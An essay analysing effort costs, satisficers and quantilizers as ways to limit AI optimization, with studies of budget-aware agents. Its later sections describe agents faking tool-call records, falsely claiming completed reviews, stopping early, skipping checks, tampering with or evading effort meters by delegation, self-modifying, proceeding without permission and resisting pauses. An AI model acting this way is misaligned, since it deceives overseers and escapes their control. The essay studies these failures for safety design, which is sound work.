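In *Laziness in AI*, Henage (2022) suggests penalizing an AI for hard work. Jon Garcia, in a comment on the post, proposes measuring that work in joules. He imagines an AI that values smiling faces and could either speak kindly to people or wire their facial muscles into permanent smiles. An energy penalty would favor speaking kindly because the harmful plan takes more energy. The same penalty would do little to deter the AI from sending a fraudulent email, which takes hardly more energy than sending an honest one.

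Designers can record money that passes through accounts they control, but bills may arrive late. Foster describes an agent that monitors a cloud computing system and responds to a fault by adding resources and running diagnostic tools. Its owners learn the cost only after the agent has gone over budget.

Actions are easy to count once someone defines what counts as one, but the definition matters. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents to finish tasks within a limited number of steps. Several of the agents made about 1.9 calls to other software per step when they had 10 steps, compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32. The agents' instructions had suggested combining calls, so this was not cheating, but the limit on steps did not limit what the agents did to the same degree.

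Charging for several resources at once makes this kind of substitution less attractive. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, use

cost = α × time + β × tokens + γ × tool calls + δ × files read

where the Greek letters are weights. The hard part is choosing them, because an agent will tend to use more of whatever is too cheap. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found a related problem when they turned off a model's reasoning. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls to the model with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off. Sun and colleagues also count the user's waiting time, at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. In one comparison, waiting made up more than 80 percent of the total cost at every setting.

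The cost can also depend on the machine's condition, as it does for a tired animal. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes a navigation system with a cost signal that rises as the battery runs down and the mission goes on. Both quantities are easy to measure, but these measurements would not include work done elsewhere on an AI's behalf unless designers extended them to cover it.

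### Laziness, satisficers and quantilizers

Henage argues that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to seek money, computing power and protection from being shut down. Most people have goals, but they don't spend sixty years gathering power to achieve them, which Henage attributes to laziness rather than lack of intelligence. In one example, half of an AI's utility (its measure of how well things are going) depends on not working too hard in the next hour. The AI secures 50 percent of its utility after one restful hour, 75 percent after two and 87.5 percent after three.

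On that schedule, resting through the tenth hour is worth less than 0.1 percent of the total, so if the reward for a task stayed the same, the AI could rest for a day and then work as hard as it liked. A penalty that didn't shrink over time would avoid this.

Laziness is one approach to mild optimization, which means designing an AI to do a job well enough and then stop, without searching for the best possible result. This is desirable mainly because designers can't specify exactly what they want. By Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal well under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it when someone pushes hard to raise the measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't tell in advance where this will happen, so they need a principled limit on how hard a general-purpose AI optimizes.

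An effort cost can help an AI stop. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 100 for filing a report and is 99 percent sure that it has done so. Checking again might make it 99.9 percent sure, which is worth another 0.9. Without an effort cost, it has a reason to keep checking as long as any doubt remains. If each check has an effort cost of 1, it stops. But the AI is still maximizing reward minus effort cost, and nothing prevents it from choosing a bizarre plan that takes little effort.

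A satisficer, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, takes the first option that exceeds a threshold instead of looking for the best one. It would still accept an extreme plan if it found that one first. The threshold also has to be achievable. In the simulations in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), exploration did not settle down when the threshold was too high. A satisficer with an impossible target might therefore keep trying for a very long time, and an effort cost or a time limit could make it stop.

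*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models by maximizing one objective while keeping the others above a threshold. The main objective still has no upper limit, and the paper does not settle whether this method reduces the harm from optimizing a flawed measure too hard.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which limits how unusual an AI's choices can be. The designers start with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, each with its own probability. The AI ranks them by how good it expects the results to be and picks at random from the top 10 percent. The expected harm is then at most ten times what it would be if the AI picked from the whole range. If one ordinary action in a thousand would cause a disaster, the chance of disaster is at most one in a hundred, even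 if every disastrous action is in the top 10 percent.

Unlike an effort cost, a quantilizer can therefore avoid a dangerous plan that takes little work, as long as people rarely do such things. But the guarantee depends on the range of ordinary actions, and MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. In another comment on Henage's post, Garrett Baker describes an AI with a 0.1 percent chance, at each action, of taking the next step toward building a bomb. If the bomb takes ten steps, the AI would finish it after about 10,000 actions on average.

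Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doesn't expect satisficers or quantilizers to be cost-effective, because they restrict an AI's planning everywhere, not just where it is dangerous. A narrower method, used in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), is to penalize unusual answers when choosing the best of several from a language model, because the program that scores the answers is less reliable on unusual ones.

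All of these methods depend on the assumption that finding a way to cheat takes more optimization than doing the job properly. Sun and colleagues report some evidence for this from a software test called SWE-Bench Pro, where GPT-5.6-sol cheated less at lower effort. It read the correct fix in the project's history on 15.9 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at very high effort. When the experimenters removed the history and restricted internet access, the model tried to look up answers online on 9.1 percent of tasks at low effort and 68.2 percent at very high effort. But cheating is sometimes easier than the work, and an effort cost would then encourage it.

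### What happens when AI systems economize

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards, have long given agents a small penalty for each step so that they reach a goal sooner. Developers now do something similar with language models. According to Lamb and colleagues, some leading models were trained with a penalty that grows steadily with the length of the output, and others with a fixed penalty for exceeding a length limit.

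These penalties apply during training. Afterwards the model keeps the habits it learned, but it is no longer penalized for using tokens. On Byrnes's account of the brain, a brain-like AGI would go on learning from its reward signals, so an effort penalty could keep influencing it.

Some models also let users choose an effort level. Thinking Machines Lab's *Thinking effort* describes a setting for its Inkling model that runs from 0 to just under 1. Raschka explains that a message specifies how much effort Inkling should use, and that its training included a penalty for each token. Even at 0, the setting discourages reasoning but doesn't prevent it. A separate token limit can cut the model off, so Inkling has both a penalty for using tokens and a cap on them. Thinking Machines Lab reports that Inkling matched another model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, on a test of computer terminal tasks while using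 a third as many tokens.

Using fewer tokens often reduces accuracy. *Length Value Model* (2026) reports results for a language model on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The original model used 6,595 tokens per answer and got 60 percent right. A version trained with a length penalty used 15 percent fewer tokens (5,599) and got 51.25 percent right, a drop of almost 9 percentage points. Steering that version toward still shorter answers reduced it to 4,949 tokens and 46.25 percent. But *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that for many models, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning only up to a point, then leveled off or fell.

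A simple length penalty can also reward a model for guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each token costs 0.0005. A 1,000-token solution that is right 80 percent of the time earns 0.3 on average, while a 10-token guess that is right 40 percent of the time earns 0.395. *HMPO* (2026) avoids this by rewarding short answers only when they are correct. *FrogNano* (2026) likewise penalizes a coding agent for length only when it completes a task successfully. The agent has an allowance of N tokens, and if it uses more, its reward is

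1 − α ln(n/N)

where n is the number of tokens it used and α sets the strength of the penalty. Each doubling costs the same, so the thousandth extra token costs less than the first. Like Rubicon's compressed costs, this puts little pressure on an agent that has already gone far over.

Other methods adjust the length penalty. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a penalty that is larger for problems the model usually gets right, so the model can think longer about hard ones. *LACONIC* (2026) adjusts the penalty during training to bring the average length toward a target, and lets it fall to zero if the model consistently stays within the target. But the average can meet the target even when a few runs are very long, and a safety limit would need to stop those runs.

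Lamb and colleagues compared penalties on use with caps on use more directly. They trained two small models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, on everyday computer tasks and a simple grid world. At every turn, the agent saw its total budget and how much remained. Before this training, the larger model stayed within its token budget less than half the time, so telling it the budget was not enough. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) had proposed that agents could adapt to such information without further training, and Lamb and colleagues note that this approach can help large models that also plan and check their work.

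They then measured how often each trained agent succeeded within its budget. The table gives each rule's average distance from the best result at each budget.

| Rule during training | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The run ends when the budget runs out | 7.56 |
| Going over budget earns −1, even if the task succeeds | 6.00 |
| All spending has a cost, from the first action | 3.75 |
| Going over budget earns nothing | 3.33 |
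| Going over budget brings a penalty that depends partly on how far over | 2.92 |

Agents that hit a hard cutoff in training did worst of these, probably because they never learned from what happened past the limit. The −1 rule generally kept agents within budget most often, but it may also have made them too hesitant near the limit. No rule made agents comply perfectly in every setting. Designers who needed a limit to hold would still have to enforce it from outside, even after training the agent to respect it.

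Another way to save effort is to start at a low effort setting. Sun and colleagues found that effort settings act more like a multiplier than a budget, since models used much more effort at high settings even on tasks they could solve at low ones. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. They then ran eight models at their lowest setting and retried at the highest only if an outside check showed that the first attempt had failed. This succeeded at least as often as always using the highest setting, partly because it allowed two attempts. The median saving was 25.3 percent on mathematics, 41.5 percent on science questions and 15.5 percent on a software test. On a terminal test, however, four of the eight models cost more this way than when always run at the highest setting.

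Yin and Feng had an agent estimate how much of a software project it needed to read before making an edit, then read more only if the edit failed. It succeeded on all 121 simulated tasks, at 85 percent lower cost than the strongest standard method and 16 percent lower cost than a method that already adapted how much it read. The simulation assumed that every agent could make the edits, so it measured wasted reading, not whether economizing makes an agent less capable.

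It is harder for a model to give up at the right time than to start with little effort. Lin and colleagues recorded five leading models on four kinds of task and asked them at each turn how much more budget they would need, or whether the task had become impossible. On every kind of task, every model underestimated the remaining budget it needed more often than it overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, the models still rated success as more than 70 percent likely after using 60 percent of the budget. Stopping when a model called a task impossible saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If a brain-like AGI were as optimistic, a penalty on predicted effort would be too small when it chose a goal, so designers would also need to penalize the effort it actually used.

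## What could go wrong if an AI's persistence depended on effort costs?

An AI with effort costs has a reason to avoid those costs as well as the work. It could pass the work to another system or interfere with how its effort is measured. Even if it did neither, it might put less effort into checking and reporting, where people would least want it to.

### Delegation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to the idea of making AI lazy in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a person who hates work and sees a chance to create a harder-working servant. The more the person hates work, the more attractive the servant becomes. In a shorter version, *Can we just make it lazy?*, they add that a lazy AI wouldn't mind "curing" its own laziness if it could do so easily.

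The discounting formula, R − kE², gives the same result. Suppose a job has a reward (R) of 200 and needs 40 units of work (E). If k is 0.25, the effort cost is 400, so the AI turns the job down. If it could do the job with 4 units of work by writing a program, the effort cost would be only 4 and the net value would be 196.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) makes a related argument. A maximizer does at least as well at a goal as a satisficer with the same goal, so becoming a maximizer is a dependable way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. If it can rewrite its own code, this may also be the easiest way. One commenter gave the example of a game-show contestant who wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. She gets 8 if she loses a coin toss, and if she wins, she can take 9 or hold out for 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the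 toss her expected prize is only 8.5. She can raise it to 9, and so meet her threshold, only by becoming a maximizer who would hold out for 10.

Another commenter replied that an agent gains nothing by becoming more ambitious if paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing to it. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer, with a limit on how much it can gain. The two agreed that their disagreement was mostly about a definition.

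Armstrong later described satisficers as merely unoptimized. They have no reason to avoid an extreme plan, even if they have little reason to pursue one. A safe design would have to be "anti-optimized", so that transforming the world scored worse than achieving the goal lazily. An effort cost seems to help because extreme plans usually take more work, but it discourages only the work that the meter records. It also gives the AI a reason to delegate, which an ordinary satisficer doesn't have.

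The obvious reply is to charge the AI for delegated work. In the example above, it would then pay for 44 units, at a cost of 484, and turn the job down. Designers would have to add up all the work before squaring it. If they charged each helper separately, n helpers sharing E units equally would cost

n × k(E/n)² = kE²/n

Ten helpers would cut the cost of the 40-unit job from 400 to 40, and a hundred would cut it to 4.

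*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) uses similar accounting to enforce a cap. An agent that delegates work must give its helpers budgets that add up to no more than its own. The rule held in all 50 runs of a system with three agents. However, one agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens before the software stopped it, because the software receives the token count for a call to a model only when the call ends.

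Agents can also overspend a combined budget when messages go missing. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe two workers who may make one payment each. The second worker pays. The first sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the system treats the payment as failed and returns the allowance, which the second worker spends. Then the first payment goes through, making three payments on a budget of two. Zhu and Wang's system keeps counting an uncertain payment against the budget until a trusted record shows whether it went through. This works only if every payment passes through a gateway that the agents can't bypass.

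Designers can count a helper's work if the helper runs in software they control. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) combined each agent's records with its helpers' records to see which files they had opened. They counted a file once even if two agents had read it, but an effort meter would have to count both readings.

Work done outside the AI is much harder to count. In *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015), Armstrong asks whether a company, an employee or a thousand pieces of code on different computers would count as a subagent. In *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), he warns that any imperfect definition invites an AI to build something just outside it. He considers measuring how much information a helper uses. For example, if a paperclip is behind one of a hundred doors, a robot that picks a door at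 random has a 1 percent chance of finding it, while a robot that listens to an announcement of the right door always finds it. Armstrong suspected that this approach would fail too. Counting the computing power and money that an AI uses avoids the need to define a subagent, but would miss the work of a person whom the AI persuades to help.

An exact copy of the AI is less worrying because it would have the same effort cost, provided that its effort was added to the same total as the original's. To build a helper without that cost, the AI would have to change the design and still make the helper pursue the AI's goals, which is the same problem its own designers faced.

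### Tampering

An AI could also change how its effort is measured without changing the work. If it could set its measured effort to zero, every job with a positive reward would become worthwhile. It might not even need to tamper with the measurement, because Rubicon's cost counters restart with each new goal. If the benefit is 1 and each step adds 0.1 to the cost, then on the utility term alone, the probability of giving up reaches one half after ten steps. An agent that renewed its goal every nine steps would never reach that probability.

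Experiments from November 2026 tested a different kind of tampering. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave small learning agents three needs that grew over time: to see new views, pick up objects and open doors. The agents earned a reward for relieving these needs,

reward = D before the action − D after it

where D is the sum of the squares of the three needs. Each need started at 0.5, so D started at 0.75. Because a rise in D counted against the agent, these rewards could never add up to more than 0.75 in an episode. In some runs, one action reset all three needs to zero.

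The agents also earned a reward for completing a task. In DoorKey, they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, they had to unlock a door and pick up a ball. The table shows how many training runs produced an agent that reliably solved the task.

| Task | Without the reset action | With the reset action |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| KeyCorridor | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

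As a control, Metoyer trained agents on the task reward alone. They solved KeyCorridor in all 20 runs. In DoorKey, under the main training settings, they succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, which was worse than agents that also had needs (20 of 20) but better than agents that could reset those needs (1 of 20).

The agents' strategy did not maximize their reward. An agent that never finished could earn at most 0.75, while one that reset its needs once or twice and also solved the task could earn at least 1.46 on each of the 200 DoorKey layouts that Metoyer checked. The agents' behavior stayed close to random, and in two of the four DoorKey settings they chose the reset less often than chance. This seems to be more a failure to learn the task than learned tampering. Metoyer suggests that frequent rewards from resetting drowned out the rare reward for finishing, but did not test this.

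Penalizing each reset helped agents solve DoorKey. They solved it in 3 of 20 runs with a penalty of 0.01 and in all 20 with a penalty of 0.1, where Metoyer had predicted only 3 successes. The study covered just two simple tasks and one learning method, and nine of its 23 hypotheses failed.

None of these agents had an effort cost, because they were penalized for resetting rather than for working. Tampering with an effort meter would also have different consequences from tampering with a need. Resetting a need is rewarding in itself, so an agent may neglect its task. Resetting an effort meter only removes a deduction, and the agent must still finish the job to earn anything, so it might work harder than its designers intended.

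More capable agents have already faked records of their work. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a large AI platform. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked calls to other software. An effort meter that relied on those transcripts could have been wrong. The best defense is to measure effort with hardware and software that the AI can't alter.

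### Poor work

Even an accurate meter of effort doesn't measure whether the effort is useful. Suppose a check has an effort cost of 1 for an AI and a 1 percent chance of catching a mistake that would lose the AI a reward of 50. The check is worth only 0.5 to the AI, so the AI skips it. If the same mistake would lose a customer 10,000, the check would be worth 100 to the customer.

Checking can be expensive. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), a method that looks for ways an agent's action could be wrong completed 1.39 to 2.25 times as many tasks, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. Consider a method that completes twice as many tasks at five times the cost. If an unchecked attempt brings an expected reward of V at a cost of C, checking is worthwhile when

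2V − 5C > V − C, which means V > 4C

An AI whose expected reward was only three times its effort cost would skip the checks, even though they would double the number of tasks it completed.

The most direct evidence that an effort penalty can weaken checking comes from *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trained a model to judge computer code. Under a constant length penalty, the model's median response fell from about 25,900 tokens to 17,200 and then to 12,900. Its average reward peaked at 0.777 at the middle length, then fell to 0.755. The early shortening mostly removed waste, but further shortening coincided with weaker verification. The drop in reward was small, and the length penalty may not have caused all of it. In response, the researchers switched the penalty on and off during training.

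Ye and Tan's results are harder to interpret. Their agents solved 70 percent of 50 logic puzzles in an urgent mode, with no extended reasoning and a 30-second limit, and 86 percent in a mode that allowed more reasoning and 90 seconds. But 26 percent of the urgent attempts ran out of time, compared with 10 percent of the others, and those extra timeouts could account for the whole difference.

Low effort may do little harm in routine work. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested agents on 14 office jobs, such as processing refunds and coding invoices. Each queue of work contained one item that the agent could complete only by using a forbidden tool. The paper concludes that low effort is enough for routine office work, but the queues were short and the rules were clear, so the result may not extend to long projects.

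An effort cost can also make an otherwise honest AI cheat. Suppose a job earns a reward of 50 and takes 10 units of work to do properly, or 2 units with a harmful shortcut. If the AI takes the shortcut, it has a 20 percent chance of getting caught and receiving a penalty of 100.

| k | Value of proper work | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 29.6 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 29 |

Raising k alone makes the shortcut the better choice. Designers could increase the penalty for shortcuts or improve how they detect them, but they would first have to know which shortcuts to look for.

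One shortcut that takes especially little effort is to report work that the AI hasn't done. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review collections of files. In 67.9 percent of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't disclose that it had left files unopened. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the planted defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file.

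Coding agents in ordinary use also sometimes report work as complete when it isn't. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to recheck a feature item by item. The agent declared all ten tasks complete, but the developer then hit an error because a database column was missing.

Smyth and colleagues point out that real work takes more effort as tasks get harder or more tedious, while claiming to have done it stays easy. An effort cost would widen that gap, although they did not add one in their experiment. Designers could reward an AI for admitting that it hasn't finished. OpenAI had trained an earlier model this way on impossible tasks, yet the later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews. Requiring agents to use helpers made them open more files, but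 most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Comparing each report with an independent record of the work seems more promising than relying on the AI to admit what it hasn't done.

Agents also stop before they need to. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models software projects with 5 to 15 steps and several hours for each step. In 52 percent of failed steps, the agent reported success without naming any problem. In another 26 percent, it named failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. The models ran at their highest available effort settings, so a low setting did not cause this. An effort cost would give them another reason to stop.

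Like an outside cutoff, an effort cost could leave work half done. Suppose an AI has moved half of a hospital's records to a new system. Finishing would bring a reward of 20 at an effort cost of 30, while leaving the records split would do 100 worth of harm. An AI that considers only its reward and effort will quit. If designers also make it count the harm, it will finish, because a loss of 10 is better than a loss of 100. They could also require it to plan safe stopping points and keep enough of its effort budget to reach the next one.

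### Waiting for a person

A cost on time makes it expensive to ask for help. If an AI earns R̄ per minute on average and a person takes τ minutes to answer, waiting has an opportunity cost of R̄τ. The AI should ask only if

p × L > c + R̄τ

where p is the chance that asking prevents a mistake, L is what the mistake would cost the AI, and c is the effort of asking.

Suppose the AI isn't sure whether it may delete some old files. Asking has a 10 percent chance of preventing a mistake that would lose it 500 units of reward, so the answer is worth 50. Asking takes negligible effort, but the answer takes an hour to arrive. If the average reward rate, R̄, is 0.5 per minute, the AI gives up 30 units by waiting, so it asks. If R̄ is 1, it would give up 60, so it goes ahead without permission. Designers who raised R̄ to make the AI abandon unproductive tasks sooner would therefore also make it consult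 people less. At the higher rate, the AI would give up 1,440 units by pausing for a day, which gives it a reason to resist an order to pause.

Rubicon's give-up rule has a similar problem. The agent in the earlier example had a 0.41 probability of giving up while it was making progress. If it stops to wait for an answer, its progress falls from 0.3 to zero and its time counter keeps running. Once its cost has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, its probability of giving up is 1 / (1 + 1.02/1.62), or about 0.61, if nothing else changes. Ye and Tan's time limits also count all time since the start, including time spent waiting for approval.

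Designers could avoid most of this by basing the effort cost on computation instead of elapsed time, or by not counting the time the AI spends waiting. The AI would gain little from asking needless questions if it couldn't work during that uncounted time. Designers would also have to leave waiting time out of the average reward rate, or the AI would still lose by asking.

### Learning and commercial pressure

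An effort cost that works at first may weaken as the AI learns. People and animals sometimes come to value effort that has led to reward, and a brain-like AGI might too. If it learned to value each unit of effort at b, a job would be worthwhile as long as

R + bE − kE² > 0

With a k of 0.25 and a reward of 4, the AI will initially do up to 4 units of work. If b rises to 1, it will do up to about 6.5 units for that reward and up to 4 units for no reward, even though the designers' setting, k, has not changed. They could detect the shift by regularly offering the AI the same test jobs for the same reward. The effect in people is small, but an AI could have far more practice than the volunteers in those experiments.

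Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained laziness to be a "surface patch" that would not survive as an AI became more capable and modified itself. They think pushing toward a goal without limit is a simpler and more stable way to plan than pushing only a little and never building anything that pushes harder. This prediction is about systems that don't exist yet, and it applies less directly to a penalty that stays in the reward function. But an AI that could change its own code might remove that penalty too.

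They also argue that companies won't make lazy AI because customers want hard-working agents. Zeng's benchmark illustrates this pressure. It gives credit for a project only if the agent passes every step, so an agent that sensibly gives up scores no better than one that fails.

However, customers also dislike paying for useless work. Ye and Tan describe two agents that got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Developers' length penalties reflect this, but some are deliberately lenient on long answers so that models can still solve hard problems, as *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes. Commercial pressure therefore favors AI that wastes little effort on easy tasks but persists with hard ones, even though a safety limit might need to stop those long pursuits.

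### Giving up on work that matters

If designers set the effort cost too high, the AI would abandon valuable work. Safety monitoring is especially vulnerable because it rarely produces a visible result. Suppose an AI watches a power plant for a fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each day, and receives a reward of 1,000 for catching it. A day of watching has an expected reward of 1. If watching takes 4 units of effort and k is 0.25, the effort cost is 4, so the AI stops watching. Designers could raise the reward above 4,000 or reward the AI for each day of watching, but a daily reward would give it an incentive to pretend to watch.

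Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that noticed that its program returned an invalid number where the documentation specified zero. It accepted the result because the previous version did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. More persistence might have exposed the fault.

Simply lowering the effort cost would bring back the original problem. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), the agents that hacked Hugging Face had tasks that were impossible under their configuration, and they looked for workarounds instead of reporting this. They should have given up. A single effort cost can't make an AI persist with a difficult safety check and also quit an impossible task unless the AI's estimates of reward and progress distinguish the two.

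### Which failures need great ability?

AI systems of ordinary ability could skip checks, make false reports and abandon tasks, since current models already do all three without a deliberate effort cost. A time cost could discourage any AI that can weigh a delay against a risk from asking for help. Tampering doesn't always take much ability either, since Metoyer's agents were small networks that did it without planning. Ordinary agents can also hand work to helpers, so designers would need to count that work from the start. Developers face commercial pressure however able the AI is.

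An AI would need much greater ability to build a more capable successor that has no effort cost, secretly recruit people, or defeat a well-protected meter. An outside cutoff could contain an ordinary system that exploited a gap in its effort cost, but a system able to do these things might also defeat the cutoff.

Greater ability also weakens the effort cost directly. As Yudkowsky and Soares observe, a smarter agent can achieve more with the same effort. If an AI gets *a* times as much done with each unit of effort, the largest job it will accept grows from √(*R*/*k*) to *a*√(*R*/*k*). With a reward *R* of 4 and a *k* of 0.25, becoming ten times as efficient would raise that limit from 4 to 40, without the AI delegating, tampering or breaking any rule. Designers would have to multiply *k* by 100 to restore the original limit.
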